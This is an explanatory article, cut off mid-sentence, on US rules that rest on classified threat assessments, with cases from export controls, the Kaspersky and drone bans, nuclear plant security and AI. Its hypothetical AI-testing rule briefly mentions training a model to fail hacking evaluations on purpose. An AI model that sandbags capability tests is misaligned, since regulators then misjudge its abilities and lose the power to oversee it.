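# Regulation based on classified threat assessments: its justification, review and audit, with applications to AI

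## What can be secret in a regulation

Regulation based on classified threat assessments is rulemaking that rests, wholly or partly, on intelligence the public may not read. For example, a government might ban a company's equipment from phone networks because its intelligence agencies judge the equipment dangerous, and publish the ban but keep the assessment secret. Officials have long regulated this way in arms and nuclear control, and now do so in telecoms, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. People who must obey such a rule may not know why it exists, and sometimes can't find out exactly what it requires. How much that matters depends on which part of the rule the government keeps secret.

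### Who makes information secret

Since Harry Truman in 1951, presidents have set US secrecy policy by executive order, a written instruction to the executive branch that needs no vote in Congress, according to the Justice Department's 2009 legal guide *Exemption 1*. A 1954 statute governs nuclear weapons information, the main exception, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*.

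The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) contains the basic test. An official may classify information, which means restricting it to approved readers, only if four conditions hold:

- The official has classification authority, which begins with the president and vice president and passes in writing to agency heads and named subordinates.
- The government owns the information, controls it, produced it or had someone produce it.
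- The information falls into one of eight subject categories. Intelligence sources and methods are in the list, and so are cryptology and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems and infrastructure.
- The official judges that disclosure could reasonably damage national security, and can describe the damage.

Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure is expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. To read it, a person needs a security clearance (an official finding of eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know". A clearance alone therefore does not entitle an engineer to see the file behind a rule that affects her employer.

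The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. It also instructs them to leave information unclassified when they significantly doubt the need to classify it, but gives nobody the right to enforce this instruction in court. Outsiders can request a document under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the agency refuses. Judges then review the classification afresh, but defer to the agency. The Justice Department's guide quotes the federal appeals court in Washington as requiring "little proof or explanation" beyond a plausible assertion that the information is properly classified.

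Most secrets arise by copying from material that is already classified. Anyone who summarizes a classified document must carry its markings into the new one, and needs no classification authority to do so. The Knight Institute reports 58,501 original decisions to classify in 2017, the last year with a government-wide count, and 49 million derivative decisions of this kind. A regulator's memo can therefore become secret because it paraphrases an intelligence report, even if nobody at the regulator decided that it should be. When only a small amount of the material in a document is secret, the order asks officials to move it into a "classified addendum" where practicable, so that the rest can circulate. A classified annex to a regulation follows the same pattern.

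### How a threat assessment expresses doubt

A threat assessment is an official judgment of what an adversary, product or technology could do, how likely that is, and how confident the analysts are. US intelligence analysts must keep likelihood and confidence separate under *Analytic Standards* (2015), the agencies' common directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates their work. The directive gives analysts seven terms for likelihood, each with a probability range.

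| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The bands are wide. Two officials can read "likely" in the same sentence and plan for quite different odds.

Confidence in a judgment depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the strength of the logic and how well the analysts understand the subject. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst might therefore write that a foreign intelligence service will very likely use AI to attack water utilities within a year, and add in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the judgment depends on a single informant. A regulator needs both statements, because the high probability is a reason to act soon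 and the low confidence is a reason to choose a rule that the agency can easily undo.

Analysts must also separate what the intelligence shows from what they assume, and consider other explanations. Congress pressed for better statements of uncertainty in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. The National Intelligence University notes that this estimate was among those that used confidence language without explaining it.

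### What a regulator ordinarily owes the public

The *Administrative Procedure Act* (1946) sets the default duties of a US regulator. An agency that wants to bind the public must first publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with its legal authority and the substance of the proposal. It must then accept and consider data and arguments from interested people. The final rule must include a concise statement of its basis and purpose, and normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that these steps are meant to give people fair warning and the agency a chance to avoid errors.

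Anyone whom the rule concretely harms can then usually go to court. Among other things, judges ask whether the agency's action was "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains this test. Under the leading case, *State Farm*, an agency fails if it relied on factors Congress did not intend, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to be a product of expertise. The court may not substitute its own judgment for the agency's, or uphold the action for reasons the agency did not give. It expects to find the essential facts behind the decision in the administrative record, which consists of the documents the agency relied on.

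The comments matter in this review. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution rule because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer one comment adequately. Secrecy weakens this process because commenters can't correct mistakes in a document they haven't seen, which leaves the agency with no objection to answer, even though a judge may be able to read the classified record in private. Courts will not review some actions at all, including those that Congress has shielded by statute.

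### Exceptions that do not depend on secrecy

The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function" from its entire rulemaking section, including the requirements for notice, public comment, a statement of basis and purpose, and a 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. By its text, the exemption does not remove review for arbitrariness, which comes from another part of the Act.

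This exemption depends on a rule's subject, so a rule on a military subject qualifies even if every fact behind it is public. In 1974 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, called the exemption too broad and proposed limiting it to matters that an executive order requires officials to keep secret. Congress has not narrowed the wording.

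The scope of the foreign affairs exemption is still disputed. In March 2025 the State Department (2025) published a determination that all federal efforts to control the transfer of "goods, services, data, technology, and other items" across US borders are a foreign affairs function. On that reading, an agency could restrict the export of AI software without seeking public comment. Claussen and Meyer (2025), in *The Trump Admin's Attempt to Redefine a 'Foreign Affairs Function'*, expected courts to reject this reading, since judges have interpreted the exemption narrowly from the start and no longer defer to agencies on what a statute means. In an early ruling that supports their prediction, a federal judge in 2026 threw out much of a rule on immigration appeals, finding that it did not "clearly and directly" involve the conduct of international relations (Ligon 2026, *Amica Center for Immigrant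 Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review*). The government's theory would have covered essentially any immigration rule (Hart-Curran and Kranz 2026, *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*). The government has appealed.

Agencies may also skip notice and comment for "good cause", when the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", and an urgent threat can qualify. The agency must publish its finding with brief reasons, and the Congressional Research Service reports that courts accept a threat to public safety as good cause only if the administrative record documents it. A regulator whose evidence is classified would therefore have to say something publicly about the emergency and document the threat in the record.

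Agencies often cite good cause to issue interim final rules, which take effect at once and are open to comment afterwards. They did so for about 71 percent of the major interim final rules that the GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed from January 2013 to January 2025. These rules can stay interim for a long time. One analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service found that agencies had issued no final rule to replace 69 percent of those from the Obama administration and 82 percent of those from the first Trump administration.

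An agency can skip public comment even when nothing about a rule is secret, and it can hold a full comment period on a rule that has a classified annex.

### Evidence, reasoning, standard and command

Suppose Congress has given an agency power over AI security, and the agency publishes a rule requiring a developer to give the government 30 days to test an AI model before release if the model solves more than 60 of 100 published hacking exercises without human help.

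The evidence is reports that intruders used models of about this strength to break into water utilities. The reasoning is the argument from those reports to a passing mark of 60 and a 30-day wait. The standard is the exercises and the passing mark, which together determine whom the rule covers. The command is to hand over the model and wait.

The agency could withhold any one of these and publish the rest. It might withhold only the reports, to protect an informant. It might release the reports but withhold the reasoning, because it could reveal how weak the utilities' defenses are. It might withhold the exercises so that no one trains a model to fail them on purpose. Or it might publish a general account of the danger, its reasoning and the exercises, but tell one developer by private letter to hold back one model.

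Most secrecy in regulation involves secret evidence, secret standards or secret orders. With secret evidence, the agency publishes a rule's text and tests but withholds facts behind the rule. This category also includes most hidden reasoning, because an argument tends to reveal the facts it starts from. With a secret standard, the agency publishes a rule but withholds the test or threshold that determines whom it covers or what it requires. A secret order is a binding command that the government sends privately to its addressee and does not publish.

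Trade secrets differ from classified information. If a developer gives the agency its training methods and the agency keeps them from rivals, the secrecy protects the developer, who already knows the secret. Classified information must be the government's own, and the regulated party is often not allowed to see it. One product can involve both kinds of secret. When an agency tests a company's model, it produces the results itself, so it may be able to classify a finding about software that the company wrote.

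Voluntary guidance differs because nobody has to follow it. Agencies can issue policy statements and interpretations of existing law without notice and comment, but these do not have the force of law, and courts often decline to review them for that reason. A confidential suggestion that a developer delay its model would be secret guidance. The developer could lawfully say no, though it might not feel free to refuse an agency with power over its business.

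### The invented rule in three forms

In the first case, only the evidence is secret. The agency publishes the exercises, the mark of 60 and the 30-day wait, but puts the reports about the water utilities in a classified annex. The developer can run the exercises itself and know the same day whether the rule covers its model, so compliance is straightforward. It can dispute whether the exercises resemble real attacks, whether 30 days is too long, and whether Congress gave the agency this power. It can also submit its own evidence, such as logs showing that models scoring 60 gave intruders little help. But it can't check whether the break-ins happened as the agency believes, whether AI made any difference to them, how confident the analysts were, or how many sources they had.

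When the standard is secret, the published rule applies to any model above "the threshold of hacking ability in the classified annex". The developer knows what will happen to a covered model but not whether its own model is covered. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) identifies the same problem in the classified test under the real Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme. The developer can be sure of complying only if it submits every model it builds. A cautious firm will hold back models that the rule doesn't cover, while a less cautious one may break the rule without knowing it. Each agency ruling helps slightly, because it shows whether the threshold is above or below a known model. The developer can still contest the agency's authority and the length of the wait, but it has little hope of showing that the threshold is too low or that the agency scored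 its model wrongly, because it has seen neither the threshold nor the test.

Now suppose there is no published rule. The agency sends the developer a letter ordering it to withhold a named model for 30 days and to keep the letter confidential. Customers know only that the product is late. The developer knows its duty more precisely than it did under the secret standard, because it knows which model to withhold, for how long and from what date, so it can comply exactly. It can also object to the agency in private, and perhaps sue. But it doesn't know whether its competitors received the same letter, so it would struggle to show unequal treatment, and it can't ask outside experts to comment on a confidential order.

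The Administrative Procedure Act leaves some room for such letters. Its definition of a rule includes statements of "particular applicability", which can mean a rule for a single company. An agency also need not publish notice of a proposed rule if it names the people subject to it and serves them personally. On its face, this exemption removes only the duty to publish. The agency would still need an exception, such as good cause, to issue the rule without first letting the developer comment.

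These forms of secrecy can also be combined. If the letter were based on the classified reports and applied the classified threshold, the developer would know only its instructions.

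## Public rules that rest on secret evidence

An intelligence report has no legal force by itself. An official with legal power must use it to make a finding in a statute's terms, for instance that a product poses an "unacceptable risk" to national security, and then impose a consequence, such as a ban on sales. US agencies have regulated weapons, computer chips, antivirus software, cars and drones in this way. The agencies differ in how much of their reasoning they publish and in whether the official who signs the rule is allowed to question the analysts' conclusions.

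### Arms and export controls

Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the president decides which items count as defense articles, which make up the US Munitions List. Exporters generally need a State Department license to send a listed item abroad. Presidents have delegated the choice of items to the secretary of state, who needs the secretary of defense's agreement to change the list. State Department regulations call for listing an item if it provides a critical military or intelligence advantage.

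To judge that, officials have to compare American equipment with what other countries can build, which is partly a question for intelligence analysts. They don't have to publish the comparison, but they do publish the list, which has 21 categories and describes many items by measurable features. A manufacturer that can't tell whether its product is on the list can ask the State Department, which consults the Pentagon and the Commerce Department before answering.

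The Commerce Control List covers goods with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools and chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains it with the State, Defense and Energy departments. Many entries come from lists the United States has negotiated with other governments, mainly in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their export controls. Those entries reflect a bargain among governments as well as any American threat assessment.

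For "emerging and foundational technologies", the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires officials to draw on public information, classified information (including material from the director of national intelligence), reviews of foreign investments, and advice from industry committees. They must also consider whether other countries are developing the technology, whether a control would work, and how it would affect American research. The process must include public comment, so an engineer can tell the government that a foreign competitor already sells the same thing, and she may know more about it than the officials do. But she can't respond to a classified report about what a foreign army plans to do with the technology, because she can't see it.

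The Entity List names companies and people to whom American exporters can ship specified goods only with a license, which the government often refuses. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides who goes on the list. It must have reasonable cause to believe, from "specific and articulable facts", that a company or person has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

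Departments with access to the intelligence sit on the committee, so a member who doubts a report can question it, vote against the listing, or take the dispute to more senior officials. The public sees only the company's name and addresses, the license requirement, and usually a sentence or two of reasons.

The entry for DJI, a Chinese company that is the world's largest maker of civilian drones, shows how little a public listing can explain. Commerce listed DJI and three other organizations in December 2020, saying that the four had enabled human rights abuses in China through "abusive genetic collection and analysis or high-technology surveillance", or had helped China export items that aid repressive governments, or both. The notice doesn't match the accusations to the organizations, though a reader can guess that DJI was accused of surveillance. DJI could ask the committee in writing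 to remove it from the list, but it would have to guess which facts to rebut. Congress has also closed most export control decisions to ordinary court review.

### The chip rules and the AI Diffusion Rule

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. It used an interim final rule, and the restrictions took effect within two weeks. (Some chipmakers had already received is-informed letters, private notices that they needed a license.)

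The rule set exact limits. It covered a chip that scored at least 4,800 on a published measure of processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could tell which of its products were covered, and it soon offered Chinese customers a chip with a slower connection that fell outside the rule. The bureau rewrote the test a year later to cover that chip.

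The bureau was less exact about its evidence. It wrote that China used advanced computing to develop weapons, speed up military planning and monitor its own people. It also cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to give the armed forces the benefit of civilian technology. Anyone can read about that policy in Chinese government documents. But the rule's value depends on how much the Chinese military relied on American chips and how much a ban would slow it down, and on those questions readers mostly had to trust the bureau.

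The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the chip controls to nearly the whole world. It largely exempted 18 allies and partners, and capped shipments to most other countries. It also controlled the export of unpublished model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, if training had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The bureau argued that such models could make it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and help governments with mass surveillance.

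These were forecasts, mostly about models that did not exist yet. Outside researchers could dispute them without a security clearance, because the argument depended on how AI abilities grow with computing power, a subject with a large public literature. But they couldn't judge how likely particular foreign governments were to obtain and misuse the models.

The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. In the announcement, the department objected to the burden on American companies and the insult to countries in the lower tier. It did not dispute the assessment of what the models could do, so readers can't tell whether officials had come to doubt the danger or only disliked the way the rule addressed it.

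### Technology supply chains under Executive Order 13873

Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019, deals with foreign technology inside the country, whereas export controls limit what leaves it. The order lets the secretary of commerce prohibit a transaction in information or communications technology if a "foreign adversary" such as China or Russia owns, controls or can direct the supplier, and the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk, including the risk of sabotage to American networks.

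The order requires the director of national intelligence to assess, at least once a year, the threats that foreign adversaries pose through this technology. The Department of Homeland Security must identify the hardware, software and services whose weaknesses could do the most damage. Both assessments go to the commerce secretary, who consults other departments before deciding. Commerce's regulations list the assessments among the things the secretary may consider, so a worrying assessment does not require a ban.

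In June 2024 Commerce first used this power to ban a company's products, prohibiting Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company, from selling antivirus software to Americans. New sales had to stop on July 20, and updates to existing copies on September 29. Before issuing the ban, the department sent the company a provisional finding and considered its reply.

A reader can follow the reasoning in the published decision. Russian law applies to Kaspersky, and the Russian government could order it to cooperate. Antivirus software needs deep access to a computer to find malicious files, and it installs updates regularly. Someone who controlled the company could therefore use an update to plant malicious code, or withhold updates and leave customers exposed. Other companies also built Kaspersky's code into their own products, so customers might not know they were running it.

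Kaspersky replied that Commerce had acted on geopolitics and theoretical concerns and had not properly evaluated its products. It offered to let an independent party verify them, but Commerce rejected the offer as inadequate. Commerce's reasoning is hard to fault, because a clean inspection gives little assurance about an update that Moscow might order months later. But the same argument would justify banning almost any self-updating program from Russia. Whether Kaspersky was a more urgent case than the others depends on what Russian intelligence services had done or intended to do, and secret evidence would matter most on that question.

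The connected-vehicle rule of January 2025 applies the argument to an entire industry. It bars certain Chinese and Russian software from new passenger cars starting with the 2027 model year, and the corresponding communications hardware from the 2030 model year. The software ban covers the systems that connect a car to outside networks and those that let it drive itself. Commerce reasoned that these systems collect data about drivers and roads, that someone with remote access could take control of a car, and that China and Russia can compel their companies to help.

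For this rule, Commerce asked for information in March 2024, published a proposal in September, and took comments both times. The proposal covered heavy trucks and buses, but the final rule left them out. Manufacturers hadn't seen the intelligence, but they could still contribute a lot because they knew how long it takes to replace a supplier and which parts of a car can send data. When a rule rests on secret evidence, a comment period works best on questions like these.

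### How drones reached the FCC's Covered List

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has much less freedom than the commerce secretary. Virtually every product that emits radio energy needs FCC authorization before it can be sold in the United States. A 2020 statute also requires the commission to keep a Covered List of communications equipment that poses an "unacceptable risk" to national security or to Americans' safety. FCC rules bar listed equipment from receiving authorization.

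The FCC's *Respondents' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed in DJI's court case, describes how equipment is added to the Covered List. Designated security agencies or Congress decide whether equipment poses an unacceptable risk, and the FCC must then list it. A Commerce decision under Executive Order 13873 can also trigger a listing. Kaspersky's information security products had been on the list since March 2022, and the FCC added another entry for its cybersecurity and antivirus software in July 2024, a month after the Commerce ban.

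In December 2024 Congress set a deadline for a security review of two Chinese drone makers, DJI and Autel Robotics. Section 1709 of that year's defense authorization act, which Rupprecht Law reproduces, gave "an appropriate national security agency" one year to determine whether either company's equipment posed an unacceptable risk. Senator Rick Scott, who pushed for the provision, described it as a mandated investigation. But if no agency reached a decision in time, the FCC had to list both companies anyway, just as if an agency had investigated and found such a risk.

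DJI wrote to several agencies during the year to ask for the review. In letters that DroneLife (2025) reported in early December, the company complained that its offers of cooperation had "gone unanswered" and cited earlier evaluations by private firms, the Interior Department and the Idaho National Laboratory.

On December 21, 2025, two days before the deadline, the FCC received a determination from a group of agencies convened by the White House. The group went far beyond the two companies, concluding that all drones and critical drone components "produced in a foreign country" posed an unacceptable risk unless the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security made an exception. The determination also covered the equipment named in section 1709.

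An FCC bureau adopted the determination the next day and attached it to *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025). The determination argues that foreign-made drones could allow "persistent surveillance, data exfiltration, and destructive operations over U.S. territory", and that a manufacturer could disable them through a software update. It also argues that dependence on foreign parts is itself a risk, because the United States needs its own drone factories in case of war. It cites executive orders, the National Security Strategy, government security guidance and a news article about the coming World Cup and Olympics as support.

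The FCC did not assess whether any of this was correct. It found that the law gave it no discretion to refuse a valid determination, or to list equipment without one. It did examine whether the determination was valid. Section 1709 calls for a decision by an agency, and this one came from a group of agencies. The FCC accepted it because several qualifying agencies had agreed to it.

The Pentagon soon made exceptions, sending a new determination on January 7, 2026 that the FCC again treated as binding. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft* (2026) explains that two groups of products came off the list until January 1, 2027. One is drones and components on the Pentagon's "Blue UAS" list, whose makers have passed supply-chain checks and cybersecurity tests, including attempts to break in. The other is products made in the United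 States with domestic components worth more than 65 percent of total component cost, and neither exemption helps DJI or Autel.

The Pentagon's reasons and the 65 percent test suggest that a good part of the drone rule is industrial policy, which needs no secret evidence and which outsiders are well placed to debate. The Pentagon described the Blue UAS products as cyber secure, yet set an end date for their exemption so that officials could reassess whether importing them threatens the American drone industry. The 65 percent test measures where a manufacturer spends its money, so a drone that passes could still contain a foreign radio with a security flaw.

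The FCC has since extended this approach to foreign-made consumer routers, power inverters and advanced robots, according to Wiley Rein's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). Manufacturers can apply to the Pentagon or Homeland Security for conditional approval, but must commit to a plan for moving production to the United States.

The original listing blocked new models and left most existing ones on sale. In July 2026, FCC staff proposed ending the import and marketing of previously authorized drones and video equipment from nine companies (sUAS News, *Rupprecht Law*, 2026). Owners could keep flying drones they already had. *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026) describes the effect on DJI models with laser scanners, thermal cameras or aerosol systems. Permanent rules for older equipment were still pending in late October, according to Wiley Rein.

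### DJI's challenge

In January 2026, DJI asked the FCC to reconsider. A month later it also went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its *Petition for Review of a Ruling of the Federal Communications Commission* (2026), DJI argues that the FCC exceeded its legal authority, skipped procedures that the statute requires, and violated the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take liberty or property without due process.

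DJI's main factual complaint, in its *Petitioners' Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026), is that the December determination did not mention the company or analyze any of its products, and that, to its knowledge, no security agency had investigated them. DJI estimated that it could lose more than $1.5 billion in 2026, including about $700 million from 14 products whose recent authorizations the FCC had set aside and $860 million from 25 models it had planned to launch.

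The FCC and the Justice Department had summarized the determination differently in their motion to dismiss the case, filed a few weeks earlier. They wrote that it included the equipment listed in section 1709 and expressed concern that producers under foreign jurisdiction, including those named in that section, could use their position to harm US security or Americans. Both descriptions are fair, because the determination gives a reason to distrust any company under Chinese law but makes no finding about what DJI's drones do.

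Before reaching any of this, the court had to decide whether it could hear the case. The government moved in March to dismiss it as premature, arguing that DJI's request for reconsideration was still open and that the law allows a lawsuit only after the full commission, not just its staff, has ruled. DJI replied that the ban had taken effect the day it was issued and that the FCC has no deadline to rule on the request. On the government's reading, the FCC could avoid review forever by never answering. DJI asked the court to pause the case for six months. The government opposed the pause and said DJI should file a new case once the commission had decided.

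Secret evidence became prominent only after the listing. *Pentagon Filing Opposes DJI Petition, Citing National Security Risks and Classified Information* (McNabb, 2026) describes an April 2026 memorandum in which the Pentagon urged the FCC to reject DJI's request. The memorandum indicated that both classified and unclassified intelligence had informed the government's position, and referred to a classified annex sent to Congress that month. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, saw the memorandum as a shift from officials' earlier, general arguments, but noted that it still proved nothing about DJI.

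The annex is hard to weigh because it reached Congress more than three months after the ban. It may contain the evidence that persuaded officials in December, or material they assembled afterwards to defend the decision. Some secret findings on Chinese drones existed before the ban. Two Republican House committee chairs had asked officials to declassify such findings before the listing, DroneLife reported, because they thought the public interest outweighed any reason for secrecy.

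Critics have also made a public case against the company. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, told the FCC that DJI had ignored documented security vulnerabilities and flaws in how its products store and transfer data. In response, DJI cited a test of two of its drone systems by the security firm OnDefend and said it showed that "our products are secure". In June, with the reconsideration request still undecided, the FCC invited comments on the test until August 28 (*Opportunity for Comment on Ex Parte Filing by SZ DJI Technology Co*, 2026).

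Outsiders can examine this evidence, and it could settle whether the tested models have particular flaws, but not whether Beijing might one day order DJI to send out a harmful update. Kaspersky's offer had the same limit. The Pentagon separately lists DJI as a Chinese military company. *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation* (McNabb, 2026) reported that an August ruling in that dispute left the FCC's restrictions in place.

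### What a reader can check

| System | Who assesses the threat | Who acts on it | May the regulator question it? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions List | State and Defense | State, if Defense agrees | Yes | Descriptions of covered items |
| Commerce Control List | Commerce, State, Defense and Energy | Commerce | Yes | Technical limits and general reasons |
| Entity List | The same four departments, sometimes with the Treasury | Their joint committee | Yes | Names and brief reasons |
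| Executive Order 13873 | The director of national intelligence and Homeland Security | Commerce | Yes | A reasoned decision or rule |
| Covered List | Security agencies, Commerce or Congress | FCC | No | The entry and, for drones, the full determination |

A reader without a security clearance might want to know four things about each rule: whether it covers her product, whether the product could cause the harm officials fear, whether a foreign government could make the manufacturer cause that harm, and whether anyone has caused it or plans to.

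Someone without access to the classified evidence can usually tell what a rule covers, since the government publishes the technical limits, the company names or the country of production. The possible harm is easiest to check for the Kaspersky decision and the car rule. Any security engineer can confirm that antivirus software has deep access to a computer, or that a modern car sends data to its maker. The foreign laws that could compel a company to cooperate are also public.

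The drone determination is weaker on both points because it is so broad. Its argument about foreign legal systems concerns "certain foreign countries", as the FCC quoted it in court, but the ban covers drones from every foreign country, including allies. Only the industrial argument covers all of them. Readers can see this mismatch because the government published the whole determination. The FCC read it too, but had no power to send it back.

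None of the public texts lets a reader verify what a foreign government has done or intends to do. That matters less for the rules on Kaspersky and cars, because Commerce could make a reasonable case for them from what the technology and the law allow. It matters most for the Entity List, where the charge is often that a company has already done something specific. DJI could answer such a charge with shipping records or contracts if it knew the date, customer and product, but the published entry omits these details.

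## Public rules with a secret standard

Officials kept secret some of the evidence behind the rules on chips, cars and drones, but published the tests. US regulators have also used a secret standard since the late 1970s, the "design basis threat", which describes the attackers that a nuclear power plant must be able to fight off.

### The attackers a nuclear plant must stop

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, publishes the description in section 73.1 of its regulations. The version it adopted in 2007 requires a plant to be ready for attackers who arrive by land or water, split into several groups, come through several entrances and are willing to kill or die. They may have help from an employee. The plant must also prepare for cyberattacks and for a truck or boat bomb timed to coincide with an assault.

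The public text leaves out the quantities, such as the number of attackers, the size of the bomb and the exact weapons. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), these are in separate "adversary characteristics documents", which draw largely on intelligence. The documents contain classified information or Safeguards Information, a protected category of nuclear security detail under the Atomic Energy Act. Only people with clearance and a need to know, including security staff at the plants, may read them. A plant's security chief can therefore work out how many guards to hire and how far from the reactor to put the barriers. Someone who lives nearby knows that the plant must withstand a truck bomb, but not how large the truck is.

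The public nearly had no say in the rule. After the September 11 attacks, the NRC sent the plants non-public orders that toughened the threat they had to defend against. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group in California, sued, arguing that the agency had revised its rule without the required procedures. The case ended when the NRC agreed to hold a rulemaking.

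The agency took comments for 105 days and received 919, almost all from individuals. Some influenced the final rule. The proposed rule described attackers working as "one or more teams", and several commenters pointed out that a plant operator could read this as permission to prepare for a single team. The NRC didn't concede that the phrase was ambiguous, but replaced it with a list of every combination a plant must be ready for. It also added cyberattacks, citing public comments as one reason.

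Comments about the number of attackers achieved less. Several people objected that plants did not have to prepare for a force comparable to the 19 hijackers of September 11. The NRC replied that one government report had counted four separate hijackings that day, while another had counted a single act by four teams, and that its own statistical analysis had considered both counts. It didn't reveal the number it had chosen. Readers can guess that it was below 19, but not how far below.

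Other commenters accused the NRC of "secret rulemaking", because it could change the withheld details at any time without telling the public. The nuclear industry wanted the rule to incorporate the secret documents formally, so that the NRC would have to consult before changing them. The NRC refused both groups, arguing that the documents were guidance with no legal force, that the public text contained every binding requirement, and that incorporating the documents might expose them to disclosure.

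This answer is legally neat but doesn't fit well with how plants are inspected. If the secret numbers don't bind anyone, a plant could prepare for fewer attackers and still claim to satisfy the public text. But it would be taking a serious risk, because inspectors test plants against the secret threat. Since 2005, Congress has required the NRC to stage a mock attack at each plant at least once every three years. A trained team with simulated weapons tries to reach equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor core or the spent fuel, and the plant's guards try to stop it. If the guards fail, the plant must put temporary protections in place before the inspectors leave.

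The public learns little about how individual plants perform, and it has to trust whoever plays the attackers. In 2004 the GAO questioned the independence of the company the industry had picked to play them, because it also supplied guards to about half of the plants.

During the comment period, the NRC gave draft copies of the secret documents to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, which had clearance and was helping plants design their defenses. New Jersey and Illinois also got copies. The NRC reported that it received no private comments on the rule, but the trade group, unlike the citizen groups, could write its public comments knowing the numbers. The commission's voting record, *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1* (2007), shows four commissioners in favor of the rule and a fifth, Gregory Jaczko, disapproving in part.

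### Public Citizen v. NRC

Public Citizen and Mothers for Peace went back to court, joined by the state of New York. They mainly objected that plants did not have to defend against a hijacked airliner. They also objected to the process, and in a reply brief Public Citizen listed the NRC's use of non-public communications among the process's fatal flaws.

The Ninth Circuit ruled for the NRC in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Judge Cynthia Holcomb Hall (2009) accepted the agency's test of whether a private security force could reasonably be expected to defend against a given threat. Guards can fight attackers who drive through a gate, but stopping an airliner would take anti-aircraft weapons, which they are not allowed to have. The NRC could therefore leave stopping airliners to the federal government and focus on limiting the damage.

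Hall rejected the secrecy argument in one paragraph, writing that the Atomic Energy Act specifically allowed the NRC to keep security information from the public and that the agency could also act on its own files and expertise. The cases the petitioners had relied on, by contrast, involved agencies that withheld ordinary factual information.

Judge Sidney Thomas agreed with the majority about the secrecy but dissented on airplane attacks. Several studies in the record, some commissioned by the NRC, had found that a crash might cause a radioactive leak or even a meltdown. The agency had cited its own reassuring engineering studies without mentioning the others. Thomas could notice the omission because the contrary studies were available to read. Nobody without a security clearance could object in the same way to the number of attackers.

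The ruling gives other regulators limited help. It depends on a statute about nuclear security, so an agency without a similar statute would need another basis for withholding information. Because the NRC maintained that every binding requirement was public, the court did not have to decide whether an agency may enforce a secret requirement.

### Pipeline directives after Colonial

In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a system that carries nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, had until then relied on voluntary cybersecurity guidelines.

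The TSA issued its first mandatory directive later that month and made it public. Operators of critical pipelines had to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, appoint a coordinator reachable at any time, and compare their practices with the guidelines. A second directive, in July, required specific technical defenses against ransomware, a recovery plan and a review of network design. The TSA announced this directive but restricted its text as "sensitive security information", which is not classified but which officials can share only with people who need it. A statute lets the TSA issue such directives immediately, without public comment, when it finds that transportation security requires it.

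Like the nuclear plant operators, the pipeline operators could read what they had to do. Many complained that the measures were too rigid and better suited to office computers than to the equipment that runs pumps and valves, which an operator can't always restart to install an update. In July 2022 the TSA published a replacement directive that set goals, such as separating control systems from office networks and detecting intrusions, and let each operator propose its own way of meeting them.

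Publication let outside engineers compare the requirements with other security standards, and let suppliers see what their customers would need. It's less clear whether publication improved the rule, because the TSA rewrote the directive at the same time, and much of the pressure to rewrite it had come from operators who had read the restricted version. Each operator's detailed security plan stayed confidential. It probably makes more sense to keep those plans secret than the directive, since an attacker would learn far more from one company's plan than from a general instruction to separate its networks.

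### What Executive Order 14409 contains

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after the AI company Anthropic revealed in April that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to do two things.

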